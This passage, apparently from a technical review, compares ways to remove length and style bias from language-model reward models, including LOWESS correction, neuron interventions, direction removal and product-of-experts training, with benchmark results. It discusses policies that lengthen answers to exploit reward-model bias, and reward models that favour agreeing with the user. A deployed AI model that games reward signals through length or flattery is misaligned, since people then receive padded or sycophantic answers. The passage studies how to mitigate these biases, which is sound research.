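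Huang and colleagues report their highest gain, 3.11 points, for a variant that applies the fixed penalty first and then fits the LOWESS curve to the penalised scores. It is hard to see why this should help, because subtracting α|x| from every score also subtracts it from each fitted line. Step 4 then cancels the penalty exactly, and the final scores should match those of LOWESS alone. The results differ, so the experiments probably combined the two corrections in some other way. The figure of 2.93 is a safer measure of the curve's own effect.

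Both figures also partly reflect the choice of benchmark. On its hardest chat questions, always picking the shorter answer would be right 90% of the time, so anything that weakens a preference for long answers will look good there. Reward models with a stronger length preference gained more on those questions (a correlation of 0.76).

AlpacaEval gives a test that doesn't depend on such labels. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models with marked length bias to score the answers of 184 language models, then measured how easily the resulting win rates could be gamed.

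| Reward model | Uncorrected | Fixed penalty | AlpacaEval's regression | LOWESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 21.2% | 13.6% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-distill | 24.4% | 12.1% | 9.5% | 9.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama3 | 30.0% | 20.2% | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 31.4% | 18.5% | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-sftreg | 31.7% | 23.4% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 32.5% | 20.5% | 14.2% | 10.5% |
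| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 32.9% | 22.0% | 13.5% | 9.6% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 37.8% | 37.8% | 18.3% | 11.8% |

With the same settings, LOWESS brought eight quite different reward models to nearly the same level. The fixed penalty did not, and it again had no effect on Eurus. The penalty also made InternLM2-7B's ranking of the 184 models less accurate. The ranking's correlation with AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking fell from 0.89 to 0.72 with the penalty, but rose to 0.93 with LOWESS.

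Subtracting the curve also brought the rankings closer to human preferences. FsfairX's correlation with Chatbot Arena's February 2024 ranking rose from 0.87 to 0.97, about what AlpacaEval's own regression achieved on the same scores. Unlike that regression, LOWESS needs only lengths and scores, so it can also correct rewards for training.

The same idea works for a judge that compares answers. Huang and colleagues converted GPT-4's preference probability p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which serve as the difference between two scores. They then fitted a curve of log-odds against the difference in length and subtracted it. The resulting ranking correlated with Chatbot Arena at 0.974, compared with 0.927 for the uncorrected judge and 0.975 for the length-controlled win rate. The method also gives a corrected value for each comparison.

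### Formatting, and two features at once

The procedure can also correct for features other than length. With c as the number of headers, lists and bold passages, LOWESS raised the RewardBench average by 1.86 points, and again nearly every model improved. Part of this gain is probably an effect of length, as with the formatting weights on Chatbot Arena.

Huang and colleagues also corrected for length and formatting together. They put the two features on a common scale, defined the nearest answers by distance in both, and fitted a surface instead of a curve. The average gain was 2.58 points, more than for formatting alone but less than the 2.93 for length alone. They suggest that the joint correction gained less than length alone because the features are correlated and the distance treats them as equally important.

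LOWESS is probably also limited by the density of the data. An answer has fewer close neighbours when they must match it on two features instead of one, and each added feature makes the shortage worse. Chatbot Arena avoids this problem by giving each style feature a single weight, which assumes that the feature's effect is linear. LOWESS does not assume a shape for the effect, but it needs much more data to correct for more than one or two features.

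### Training a policy on the corrected scores

To test whether corrected scores make better training signals, Huang and colleagues ran DPO on two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, with two reward models, FsfairX and GRM-Llama3-8B-sftreg. For each instruction, they used the highest-scoring of five answers as the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. Only the scores changed between runs. They chose DPO because all the answers can be sampled and scored before training starts, so the curve can be fitted to the complete batch. The fit adds half a minute to a DPO run that takes two to three hours on eight GPUs.

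Each cell below gives four values: the model before DPO, then after DPO with the original scores, the penalised scores and the LOWESS scores.

| Language model and reward model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average answer length (characters) | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FsfairX | 23.9 / 41.8 / 50.0 / 51.4 | 1967 / 2404 / 1989 / 1867 | 62.7 / 60.5 / 61.8 / 61.9 |
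| Llama, GRM | 23.9 / 41.0 / 48.4 / 50.5 | 1967 / 2438 / 1996 / 1858 | 62.7 / 60.9 / 62.1 / 61.8 |
| Gemma, FsfairX | 47.0 / 62.8 / 67.5 / 69.5 | 1521 / 2365 / 1491 / 1798 | 63.7 / 58.9 / 60.5 / 60.8 |
| Gemma, GRM | 47.0 / 63.2 / 66.3 / 70.5 | 1521 / 2106 / 1426 / 1780 | 63.7 / 55.3 / 57.3 / 58.3 |

LOWESS beat the original scores by 7 to 10 points of length-controlled win rate in every pairing. The fixed penalty achieved about four fifths of that gain with Llama, but less than half with Gemma and GRM. DPO with the original scores made answers 22% to 55% longer. With LOWESS, Llama's answers were slightly shorter than before DPO and Gemma's were somewhat longer.

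Results on the eight benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, were less encouraging. DPO lowered the average score in every run, and both corrections only made the drop smaller. These results are still useful evidence because most of the tests have fixed answers, so longer responses don't earn higher scores.

As γ increased from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, the win rate generally rose and answers generally got shorter. The full correction (γ = 1) gave the highest win rate in all four pairings.

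The experiment's main weakness is its headline measure, the length-controlled win rate. This measure is itself corrected for length, so a policy trained on length-corrected scores has a built-in advantage. The paper doesn't report raw win rates, which would have shown how often the judge preferred the shorter answers.

### Fixing neurons at a typical value

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports raw win rates as part of its argument that score-level corrections are too coarse. Its method, CIRM, changes the reward model's internal computation instead of adjusting the final score. Like LOWESS, it requires no retraining.

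They measure five features of an answer: its length, number of paragraphs, share of words that also occur in the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. On 500 examples from RewardBench, they compute the rank correlation between each feature and the activation of every neuron at the answer's last token. For each feature, they pick the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest. When the reward model scores a new answer, they replace each of these neurons' activations with that neuron's median over the 500 examples.

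If m* stands for those medians, the estimated margin is

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*).

This is a controlled direct effect, which the length-controlled win rate also estimates, but here the mediator is a set of neurons instead of length. A separate k for each feature allows 16,807 combinations, and the search tried 100 of them. It selected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM-Gemma2-2B and 0.085% in FsfairX. Most neurons with strong correlations were in the early layers, which suggests that the models encode these features before they process much of the meaning.

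The comparison with older corrections splits RewardBench by whether the better answer is the longer or the shorter one.

| Reward model | Correction | Accuracy, better answer longer | Accuracy, better answer shorter | All test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | None | 89.9% | 89.3% | 89.0% |
| | Fixed penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% | 89.1% |
| | LOWESS | 90.6% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| | CIRM | 90.2% | 89.4% | 89.1% |
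| FsfairX | None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 86.7% |
| | Fixed penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
| | LOWESS | 93.5% | 86.0% | 90.1% |
| | CIRM | 95.3% | 78.0% | 86.8% |

In three of the four cases, the penalty or LOWESS lost accuracy where the better answer was longer. Shinoda and colleagues treat this as a defect that CIRM avoids, but on FsfairX, the model with a serious length bias, CIRM avoids it by hardly changing anything. LOWESS lost 1.7 points on that model where the better answer was longer, gained 8 where it was shorter, and finished more than 3 points ahead of CIRM overall.

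A successful correction should also cause some loss of this kind. A reward model that favours long answers will get some pairs right only because the better answer is longer, and it should lose those points once the preference is gone. The effect can be seen on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, and the incorrect answer has it in hard pairs, so a model with no style preference would do equally well on both. LOWESS took GRM from 86.7% on easy pairs and 45.7% on hard ones to a nearly equal 69.5% and 67.0%.

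LOWESS overcorrected FsfairX. Accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on easy pairs and rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on hard ones, so the corrected model favoured plain answers, and its overall accuracy was unchanged. The preference pairs that Shinoda and colleagues built for DPO show the same overcorrection. The preferred answer had more characters in 63% of pairs with FsfairX's original scores and in 42% with LOWESS, although removing the length preference within each prompt should have left the figure near 50%. Fitting one curve across all prompts could well cause this error. In a later best-of-N comparison by Fein and colleagues, that approach also did worse than a correction inside the network. The fixed penalty was again poorly scaled, and for GRM it lowered the share of pairs with a longer preferred answer from 55% to 26%.

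The conclusion from the DPO results depends on which win rate one trusts. Shinoda and colleagues used the same Llama and Gemma models and the same sets of sampled answers. LOWESS raised the length-controlled win rate in all four pairings, by 1 to 5 points, which is less than Huang and colleagues had found. However, it lowered the raw win rate in three of them, with the largest drop for Gemma with FsfairX, from 58.6% to 51.3%. CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.4 to 4.4 points and raised the raw win rate in three of the four pairings.

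The judge's bias toward longer answers explains part of any drop in the raw win rate, so a drop doesn't prove that answers got worse. But CIRM barely shortened answers. Llama trained with FsfairX averaged 2,368 characters per answer with the original scores and 2,345 with CIRM, compared with 1,968 before DPO. CIRM looks like a mild correction that leaves most of the length incentive in place, while LOWESS is a strong one that sometimes overcorrects.

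### Removing a direction from the reward model's internal state

Fein and colleagues also intervene inside the network, but at a single point: the internal state h at the answer's last token, just before the final layer turns it into a score. They average h over verbose correct answers to school mathematics problems, subtract the average over concise correct answers to the same problems, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that should represent verbosity. Each new answer's state then loses its component along p:

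h′ = h − α (p · h) p,

with α = 1 for complete removal. Suppose the final layer is linear, so that the score is w · h plus a constant. The corrected score is then

r′ = r − α (w · p)(p · h).

So this method also subtracts a term from the score, but the term depends on p · h, an internal measure of verbosity, instead of character count.

This method also separates bias from quality differently than LOWESS does. Because both answers in each pair are correct, it doesn't assume that average quality is equal across lengths in ordinary data. Unlike LOWESS, it requires access to the reward model's internals and rewrites that change verbosity without affecting quality.

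Fein and colleagues tested the correction on the padded mathematics answers, where a reward model must rank a correct answer above a wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer: before → after | Verbose correct answer: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
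| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The gap between concise and verbose answers narrowed for all five models. DeBERTa's fall to 46.6% is a sign that the correction worked, because its high accuracy on verbose answers came from their length rather than any ability to judge the mathematics.

A direction learned from mathematics corrects length bias less reliably on other prompts. On RewardBench 2, a broader and newer benchmark, removing it cut the correlation between length and DeBERTa's scores from 0.61 to 0.07, but raised the correlation for AllenAI-Llama-8B from 0.37 to 0.44. The second model's scores already rose with length on these prompts, so the correction strengthened the association, though Fein and colleagues regard this as the intended effect on a model that penalises verbosity too heavily. The increase could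 be harmless if long answers on RewardBench 2 tend to be better. It could also mean that the model penalises length in mathematics and rewards it elsewhere, in which case a single direction can't correct both biases. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The same technique reduced reward models' bias against answers that express doubt, which counting characters or headings would not reveal. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. After Fein and colleagues removed the corresponding direction, the drop was less than 2 points for every model. They also found that scores depended on the correct option's position in a list. Removing position directions nearly eliminated this effect for DeBERTa on multiple-choice mathematics but made no difference for Skywork-Llama-8B.

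The method worked poorly for agreement with the user. On questions that the reward models otherwise ranked correctly, they still preferred a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time if the user had suggested it. Removing an agreement direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B reduced this rate from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of reasoning tasks. But when the user was right and the model would otherwise have been wrong, the removal also reduced how often the model followed the user, from 57.0% to 16.8%. No fixed deduction for agreeing can be correct in both cases, because agreement is good only when the user is right.

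A second persistent problem was a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each answer was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the rewards. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Fein and colleagues expect that no single direction will remove this preference, because style is closely tied to content and varies from prompt to prompt.

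## Training a reward model alongside a bias-only expert

LOWESS and the edits to a network's internals are applied to a reward model that has already learned to use length. Joint training is meant to prevent this by training the main expert together with a bias expert, usually as a product of experts. Each expert assigns a probability to every option, and the combined probability is proportional to the product of the two.

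### Multiplying two experts' probabilities

A preference pair has only two options. Suppose the main expert gives answer x₁ a probability p of being preferred to x₂, and the bias expert gives it a probability q. The products are pq for x₁ and (1 − p)(1 − q) for x₂. These don't sum to 1, so we divide by their total:

P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Both probabilities come from scores through the Bradley-Terry model. Write Δ_main for the main expert's score for x₁ minus its score for x₂, and Δ_bias for the same difference from the bias expert. Then p = σ(Δ_main), and the definition of σ gives (1 − p)/p = e^(−Δ_main). The same holds for q and Δ_bias. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by pq therefore gives

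P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ_main) · e^(−Δ_bias)) = σ(Δ_main + Δ_bias).

Multiplying the two experts' probabilities and renormalising is the same as adding their score differences. If the main expert gives x₁ 60% and the bias expert gives it 80%, the products are 0.48 for x₁ and 0.08 for the alternative, so the combined probability of x₁ is 86%. An expert that gives 50% leaves the other's probability unchanged.

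The sum has the same form as the earlier equation r(x) = q(x) + b(c(x)), but joint training fits both terms to people's choices.

### Why the main expert learns little from predictable pairs

From here on, let both differences be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(Δ_main + Δ_bias),

and its slope with respect to the main expert's difference is

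∂loss/∂Δ_main = −(1 − σ(Δ_main + Δ_bias)).

The expression in brackets is the probability that the two experts together still give to the rejected answer. It determines how strongly training on the pair raises the main expert's score for the chosen answer. Before the main expert has learned to prefer either answer, Δ_main = 0. If the bias expert also scores the two answers equally, the expression equals 0.5, as in ordinary training. If the bias expert gives the chosen answer a probability of 95%, the expression equals 0.05, and if it gives the chosen answer 5%, the expression equals 0.95.

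Suppose the bias expert gives the longer answer a 95% chance of winning in each of 100 pairs, and the longer answer wins 95 of them. Those 95 pairs push the main expert towards longer answers with a total force of 95 × 0.05 = 4.75, and the other five push it towards shorter answers with a total force of 5 × 0.95 = 4.75. The two forces cancel, so a main expert that is neutral about length stays neutral. In ordinary training the forces would be 47.5 and 2.5, and the reward model would quickly learn to prefer longer answers.

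### From sentence pairs to reward models

The method comes from work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers asked to write a contradicting sentence often just negated the original, so a model could do well on the data by treating the word "not" as a sign of contradiction. To address this, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a model given only the suspect features. They then froze it and trained the main model with the two models' predicted probabilities multiplied together. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, proposed nearly the same procedure at the same time.

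Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained the main model and the bias model together. The combined loss updated only the main model. The bias model had its own loss, so it learned what it would have learned alone. On a fact-checking test in which the claim by itself gives no clue to the right label, this method raised accuracy from 56.5% to 66.3%. Researchers still use it for language inference, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

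Clark and colleagues justified the product by assuming that, once the right label is known, the biased features carry no further information about the rest of the input. They also built a case where this assumption fails. A token at the start of a sentence usually revealed the label, and a marker at the end showed whether that token was reliable. The bias model saw only the token, while the main model saw both. When the marker showed that the token was unreliable, the main model learned to cancel the bias model's guess in advance. Used alone, the main model gave the label suggested by the token an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would have given 33%. They fixed this by letting the main model learn how much weight to give the bias model on each example, which raised the average to 34.5%.

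Length could easily break the assumption in the same way. Suppose people mostly prefer longer answers but don't care about length when they ask for a date or a name. A bias expert whose only input was the answers' lengths would overestimate the longer answer's chances on such questions. The main expert can recognise these questions, so it would learn to penalise length on them to compensate, and the penalty would remain after the bias expert was removed.

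### One loss for both experts

Shen and colleagues applied the product of experts to reward models in 2023. Their 7-billion-parameter main expert starts from a model trained to follow instructions, and their much smaller bias expert starts from BLOOMZ, a pretrained model. Both experts take the prompt and the answer as input, and neither receives the length as a number.

A small size, a higher learning rate and added noise should limit the bias expert to crude patterns. Shen and colleagues describe its learning rate as typically three times the main expert's, but their listed settings are 8 × 10⁻⁶ for the bias expert and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the main expert, a ratio of 1.6. They add Gaussian noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. This obscures which words an answer contains but leaves the number of tokens unchanged.

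Unlike Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, they train both experts on the combined loss alone. This loss depends only on the sum Δ_main + Δ_bias, so moving any part of the score from one expert to the other leaves it unchanged. The loss therefore does not favour putting length in the bias expert and quality in the main expert. Whether they separate this way depends entirely on the experts' difference in size, the learning rates and the noise.

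The formula that Shen and colleagues print differs from the one derived above. They define the combined reward as

r̂ = softmax(log r_main + log r_bias),

where softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that sum to 1, and then put the difference between two values of r̂ through σ. This can't be right as it stands, because reward scores may be negative and negative numbers have no real logarithm. The logarithms would make sense if r_main and r_bias were positive strengths, such as e raised to the score. But then a softmax over the two answers already gives the preference probability, and σ would be applied to a difference between −1 and 1. The model could never be more than 73% confident in a choice.

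Taken literally, the formula would also invalidate much of the gradient argument. When the experts together give the chosen answer a probability of only 5%, the gradient on the main expert's score would have a magnitude of about 0.07 instead of 0.95, so the pairs that ought to correct a length preference would hardly affect training. The formula may well be loose notation for the standard product, but anyone reimplementing the method should add the scores directly.

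### What happened to answer length

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on rm-static and on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations in which crowd workers chose the more helpful or less harmful reply. They then used PPO to train versions of BLOOMZ, LLaMA and Alpaca, all early open models, with the main expert's score as the reward. The lengths below are probably in characters, since PPO capped answers at 512 tokens. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between reward and length on HH-RLHF.

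| Model | Length on HH-RLHF: before PPO / ordinary reward / main expert | Length on rm-static: before PPO / ordinary reward / main expert | Reward-length correlation: ordinary → main expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 / 513 / 507 | 494 / 517 / 501 | 0.387 → 0.235 |
| LLaMA | 468 / 503 / 485 | 473 / 513 / 489 | 0.263 → 0.242 |
| Alpaca | 513 / 689 / 586 | 532 / 721 / 617 | 0.179 → 0.135 |

Answers got longer in every run, but they grew 50% to 70% less with the main expert than with the ordinary reward model. They kept getting longer throughout PPO with the ordinary reward model, but levelled off after a small rise with the main expert.

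The correlations fell much less evenly. LLaMA's barely changed, and all three remained well above zero. Part of the remaining correlation may be legitimate, if longer replies in this data are often better. The correlations also poorly predicted how much PPO would lengthen answers. Alpaca's ordinary reward model had the weakest correlation with length, but the Alpaca policy's answers grew by far the most.

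Human raters preferred the Alpaca policy trained with the main expert to one trained with ordinary PPO 57.47% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The win rate was 59.56% when GPT-4 judged the responses and 61.43% with AlpacaFarm, an automated evaluator. Against the same model before any PPO, the win rates were lower, at 54.23%, 56.42% and 59.42% respectively. This suggests that ordinary PPO had made the model slightly worse, which would make it a weak baseline. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that the human evaluation used only a limited number of samples.

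They report that their method raises rewards while shortening answers, but the gain in reward depends on which reward model scores the answers. A third-party reward model built on GPT-J scored the policies trained with the main expert slightly below the ordinary PPO policies in all six comparisons, possibly because it also gives longer answers higher scores.

On test pairs from HH-RLHF, an ordinary BLOOMZ reward model chose correctly 66.94% of the time. The product of experts raised this to 67.11%, and adding noise raised it to 67.53%. The table labels these rows "w/o", but the surrounding text only makes sense if they mean "with". Gains this small are weak evidence about whether the method works. It is perhaps more informative that accuracy didn't fall, since a working length correction can lower it somewhat, as LOWESS did on some pairs.

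Although these experiments are all old now, *CoLD* (2025) lists the method among ways to debias reward models, and later PPO comparisons use it as a baseline.

### Did the bias expert learn only length?

Some of the evidence suggests that the bias expert did learn length. When Shen and colleagues trained an Alpaca policy on the bias expert's score alone, its answers on HH-RLHF reached 684 characters, close to the 689 from the ordinary reward. The GPT-J reward model scored the bias-expert policy's answers at 0.148, below the 0.191 it gave the policy before PPO. One would expect a pure length bias to lengthen answers and make them worse.

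The bias expert's accuracy is much harder to reconcile with this. In the ablation above, it chose correctly on 66.73% of pairs without noise and 66.58% with noise, within a percentage point of the main expert. A second ablation varied the size of the models.

| Size | Bias expert's accuracy | Main expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 56.4% | 57.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| 3 billion | 62.3% | 63.2% |
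| 7.1 billion | 66.7% | 67.5% |

It isn't clear which models these sizes refer to. If only the bias expert's size varied, a 7-billion-parameter main expert would score 57.1% with the recommended 560-million-parameter bias expert, which contradicts the 67.53% in the other ablation. More likely, both experts changed size together, but then a 560-million-parameter bias expert scores 56.4% in one ablation and about 66.6% in the other.

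Length alone does not predict choices on HH-RLHF very well, which matters for interpreting these figures. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) puts the average difference between chosen and rejected replies at about 16 characters. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024), Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues tested a length-based rule on a tenth of the dataset and found that it was right 52.4% of the time among the 89% of pairs where it made a choice. On a smaller part of HH-RLHF, *Best-of-Venom* (2024) reports 58.9% for always picking the longer reply.

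A bias expert that had learned only length should score between 52% and 59%, depending on the exact test pairs. One that scores 66.7% must have learned considerably more. Some of that could be other surface features, such as refusals or a polite tone, but some is probably content. Small models can also learn more than length. In the *Best-of-Venom* experiments, a reward model with 330 million parameters reached 70.5% on the same kind of pairs where length alone scored 58.9%.

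A score of 56.4% would be consistent with a bias expert that uses only length. But the main expert trained with it scored 57.1%, so the main expert would have learned almost nothing beyond what length can predict. Neither reading gives us both a bias expert limited to length and a main expert that has learned much more.

The noise result supports the same conclusion. If the noise had destroyed the meaning of the text, a bias expert that relied on meaning should have dropped to the accuracy of length alone. Its accuracy fell by only 0.15 points, so either the noise was too weak or the model learned to extract the meaning despite it.

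Shen and colleagues report only overall accuracy. Separate accuracies for pairs with a longer and a shorter chosen answer, like those Shinoda and colleagues reported, could have settled the matter. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a model that ranks purely by length gets every pair with a longer chosen answer right. Such a model would get every pair with a shorter chosen answer wrong.

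If the bias expert has learned to judge content, the main expert may learn less, because pairs that the bias expert predicts correctly for good reasons lose weight in training just like those it predicts from length. He and colleagues warned of this in their own setting, where a model that saw only which words two sentences contained, without their order, reached 81.2% on a standard inference dataset. They point out that not all of this success comes from bias, since the words also carry some of the meaning.

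The other possibility is that both experts learn the same things. Suppose an ordinary reward model would give quality a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5. If each expert learns half of both, the main expert has weights of 0.5 and 0.25. Discarding the bias expert then halves every score but doesn't change the trade-off between quality and length.

The main expert's accuracy of 67.5% suggests that this kind of duplication was the larger problem, as do the scores that one of the LLaMA main experts gave to the Alpaca policies. On HH-RLHF, it gave answers an average of 2.15 before PPO, 2.85 after PPO with Shen and colleagues' method, and 2.93 after PPO with the bias expert alone. On rm-static, the last two figures were 3.43 and 3.85. A main expert free of the bias should not have given such high scores to answers optimised for the bias expert. Some of the length bias did move to the bias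 expert, as the shorter answers after PPO show. Smaller scores alone don't explain the shorter answers, because Shen and colleagues normalised rewards before PPO.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) had already run into both problems in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*. They trained a small and a large model together, also without specifying the bias the small one should learn. When they instead trained the small model first and froze it, the large one always did poorly, sometimes little better than chance. They think the small model had learned far more than the bias, so the large one avoided valid ways of solving the task. When both models were the same size, the one meant to capture the bias often matched or beat the main one on ordinary test data.

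Their own method had two safeguards that Shen and colleagues' lacks. The small model had its own additional loss, and a constraint on the final layers discouraged the two models from using the same information. On questions about images, where the typical answers change between training and testing, accuracy was 66.1% with the constraint, 37.3% without it, and 57.7% for an ordinary model. These figures leave out a further step that removes implausible answers. The constraint did not always help, as it made almost no difference on sentence pairs and slightly hurt performance on animal photographs.

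*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) groups Shen and colleagues' approach with methods that tackle a single bias, which researchers have to identify first. This fits the approach's aim better than its mechanism, because a bias expert that reads the whole text can learn anything that is easy to learn. In some later methods, the bias expert sees only the length, so it can't learn from the content.

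### When the bias expert is overconfident

Even a bias expert that knows nothing except length can mislead the main expert if its probabilities are wrong. The pushes in the earlier example cancelled because the bias expert was well calibrated: it gave the longer answer 95%, and the longer answer won 95% of the time. Suppose instead that longer answers win 80% of the time, and consider two answers that differ only in length. Training settles where the combined probability matches the observed 80%, so

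Δ_main = log(0.8 / 0.2) − Δ_bias.

| Bias expert's probability for the longer answer | Main expert's probability for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 17% |

An underconfident bias expert leaves part of the length preference in the main expert, while an overconfident one makes the main expert over-correct by favouring short answers to bring the combined probability back down to 80%.

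Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, proved a general version of this for tasks with two labels. Once the bias model's calibration error exceeds a threshold, the main model agrees less often with an unbiased predictor as the error grows. They also proved that the main model departs from the best prediction on ordinary data exactly when the bias model gives that prediction a higher probability than the full input warrants. An overconfident bias model can therefore harm the main model both on data where the bias holds and on data where it doesn't.

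They found that the bias models in common use were poorly calibrated, and added a step between the two stages of training to fix this. The simplest version, temperature scaling, divides the bias model's scores by a constant chosen to make its probabilities fit the data. A more flexible version, Dirichlet calibration, worked better. With a product of experts, it raised accuracy on the fact-checking test from 62.0% to 65.9%, compared with 56.5% for a model with no debiasing. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that count shared words, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.7%, though results there varied by several points between runs. Accuracy on ordinary test data also rose. The gains were less consistent for image classification.

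Xiong and colleagues studied only bias models that are trained first and then frozen. They left joint training for later work because the bias model's influence is harder to measure when both models train together. The problem is probably worse in Shen and colleagues' version, because the shared loss depends only on the combined probability. The bias expert can therefore be overconfident without raising the loss, as long as the main expert compensates. Recalibrating the bias expert after training would not help, because the main expert's scores would still include that compensation.

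## Joint training with a bias model that is given the length

Shen and colleagues' bias expert had to learn length from noisy text, and it probably learned other things too. Developers can avoid this by measuring the length and giving it to the bias model during training. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) has the simplest version. It splits the reward into a quality component and a length component, and includes the length component in the reward model's training loss. The length component is just a coefficient times the answer's length, so it can't learn anything about content.

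Giving the bias model the length doesn't keep the length effect out of the quality component, which is a language model that reads the whole answer and can infer its length. If training also learns the length coefficient, the preference loss can't determine which component should hold the length effect, as with Shen and colleagues' two experts. ODIN, FiMi-RM and CoLD therefore add a decorrelation penalty, a loss term that grows as the quality component's score becomes more correlated with length.

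### Two heads on one network

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues use a single language model for both experts. Instead of the usual single score, its final layer turns the internal state h at the answer's last token into a quality score and a length score:

r_Q = W_Q · h and r_L = W_L · h.

Their sum goes into the usual preference loss,

L_rank = −log σ(Δr_Q + Δr_L),

where Δ means the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. This is again a product of two experts. The sum equals (W_Q + W_L) · h, which an ordinary reward model could also compute, so the second head does not help to predict preferences. What matters is how training divides the score between the heads, and for this the method adds a length loss:

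L_len = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length).

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head's output is perfectly correlated with length and the quality head's output is uncorrelated with it. The length head still takes the same internal state as input as the quality head, so the measured length is used only in this loss.

Training computes L_len separately for the chosen and the rejected answers. This seems sensible because chosen answers are longer on average. In a mixed batch, a quality head that correctly scored chosen answers higher would produce scores that correlate with length, and L_len would penalize it.

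Correlations estimated from small batches are noisy, so Chen, Zhu and colleagues add an orthogonality loss, L_orth = |W_Q · W_L|, which is zero when the two weight vectors are at right angles. They expect it to make the network represent length and quality in separate parts of h. It could not replace the length loss, because the two heads' outputs can be correlated even when their weight vectors are at right angles. The covariance between the outputs is W_Q Σ W_Lᵀ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of h, and orthogonal weight vectors make it zero only in special cases, such as when h varies equally in every direction.

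The full loss is

L = L_rank + λ_L · (L_len for chosen + L_len for rejected) + λ_O · L_orth,

with both λ values set to 1. A quality head with all its weights at zero would avoid both penalties without learning anything, so the method also normalises the weights. Before reinforcement learning, developers drop the length head and use r_Q alone as the reward.

### A correlation near zero

Chen, Zhu and colleagues started from Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, and trained their reward models on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The 2024 conference version of *ODIN* gives these results on held-out pairs.

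| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, better answer longer | Accuracy, better answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without orthogonality loss | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost vanished at a cost of less than one point of accuracy. The orthogonality loss made little difference to either.

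The results in the last two columns are less impressive. When the shorter answer was better, ODIN still chose correctly less than half the time. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of all the pairs. The accuracies imply that the ordinary reward model picked the longer answer about 78% of the time and ODIN about 73%, so ODIN removed less than half of the excess over the human rate.

A correlation pooled over many prompts can miss a preference of this kind. Suppose answers of 100 and 200 tokens to an easy question score 1 and 2, while answers of 200 and 300 tokens to a harder question score 0 and 1. The correlation between length and score across the four answers is zero, even though the longer answer scores higher on both questions. Fitting one LOWESS curve to all prompts has the same weakness.

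### ODIN's policies

The policy experiments belong to the history of the subject by now, but their design dealt with the judge's own length bias better than many later ones. Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on 7,494 prompts with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler method that compares each answer's reward with the reward of the policy's most likely answer. GPT-4 then compared each trained policy with the original Vicuna on 300 open-ended prompts, seeing each pair in both orders. The win score was

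50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / number of prompts.

Because GPT-4 favours long answers, a single win score could reflect length rather than quality. Each method was therefore trained under many settings, and each policy's win score was plotted against its average answer length. The methods were then compared by the highest score each reached at each length. These highest scores form the upper edge of the plot, called a Pareto front.

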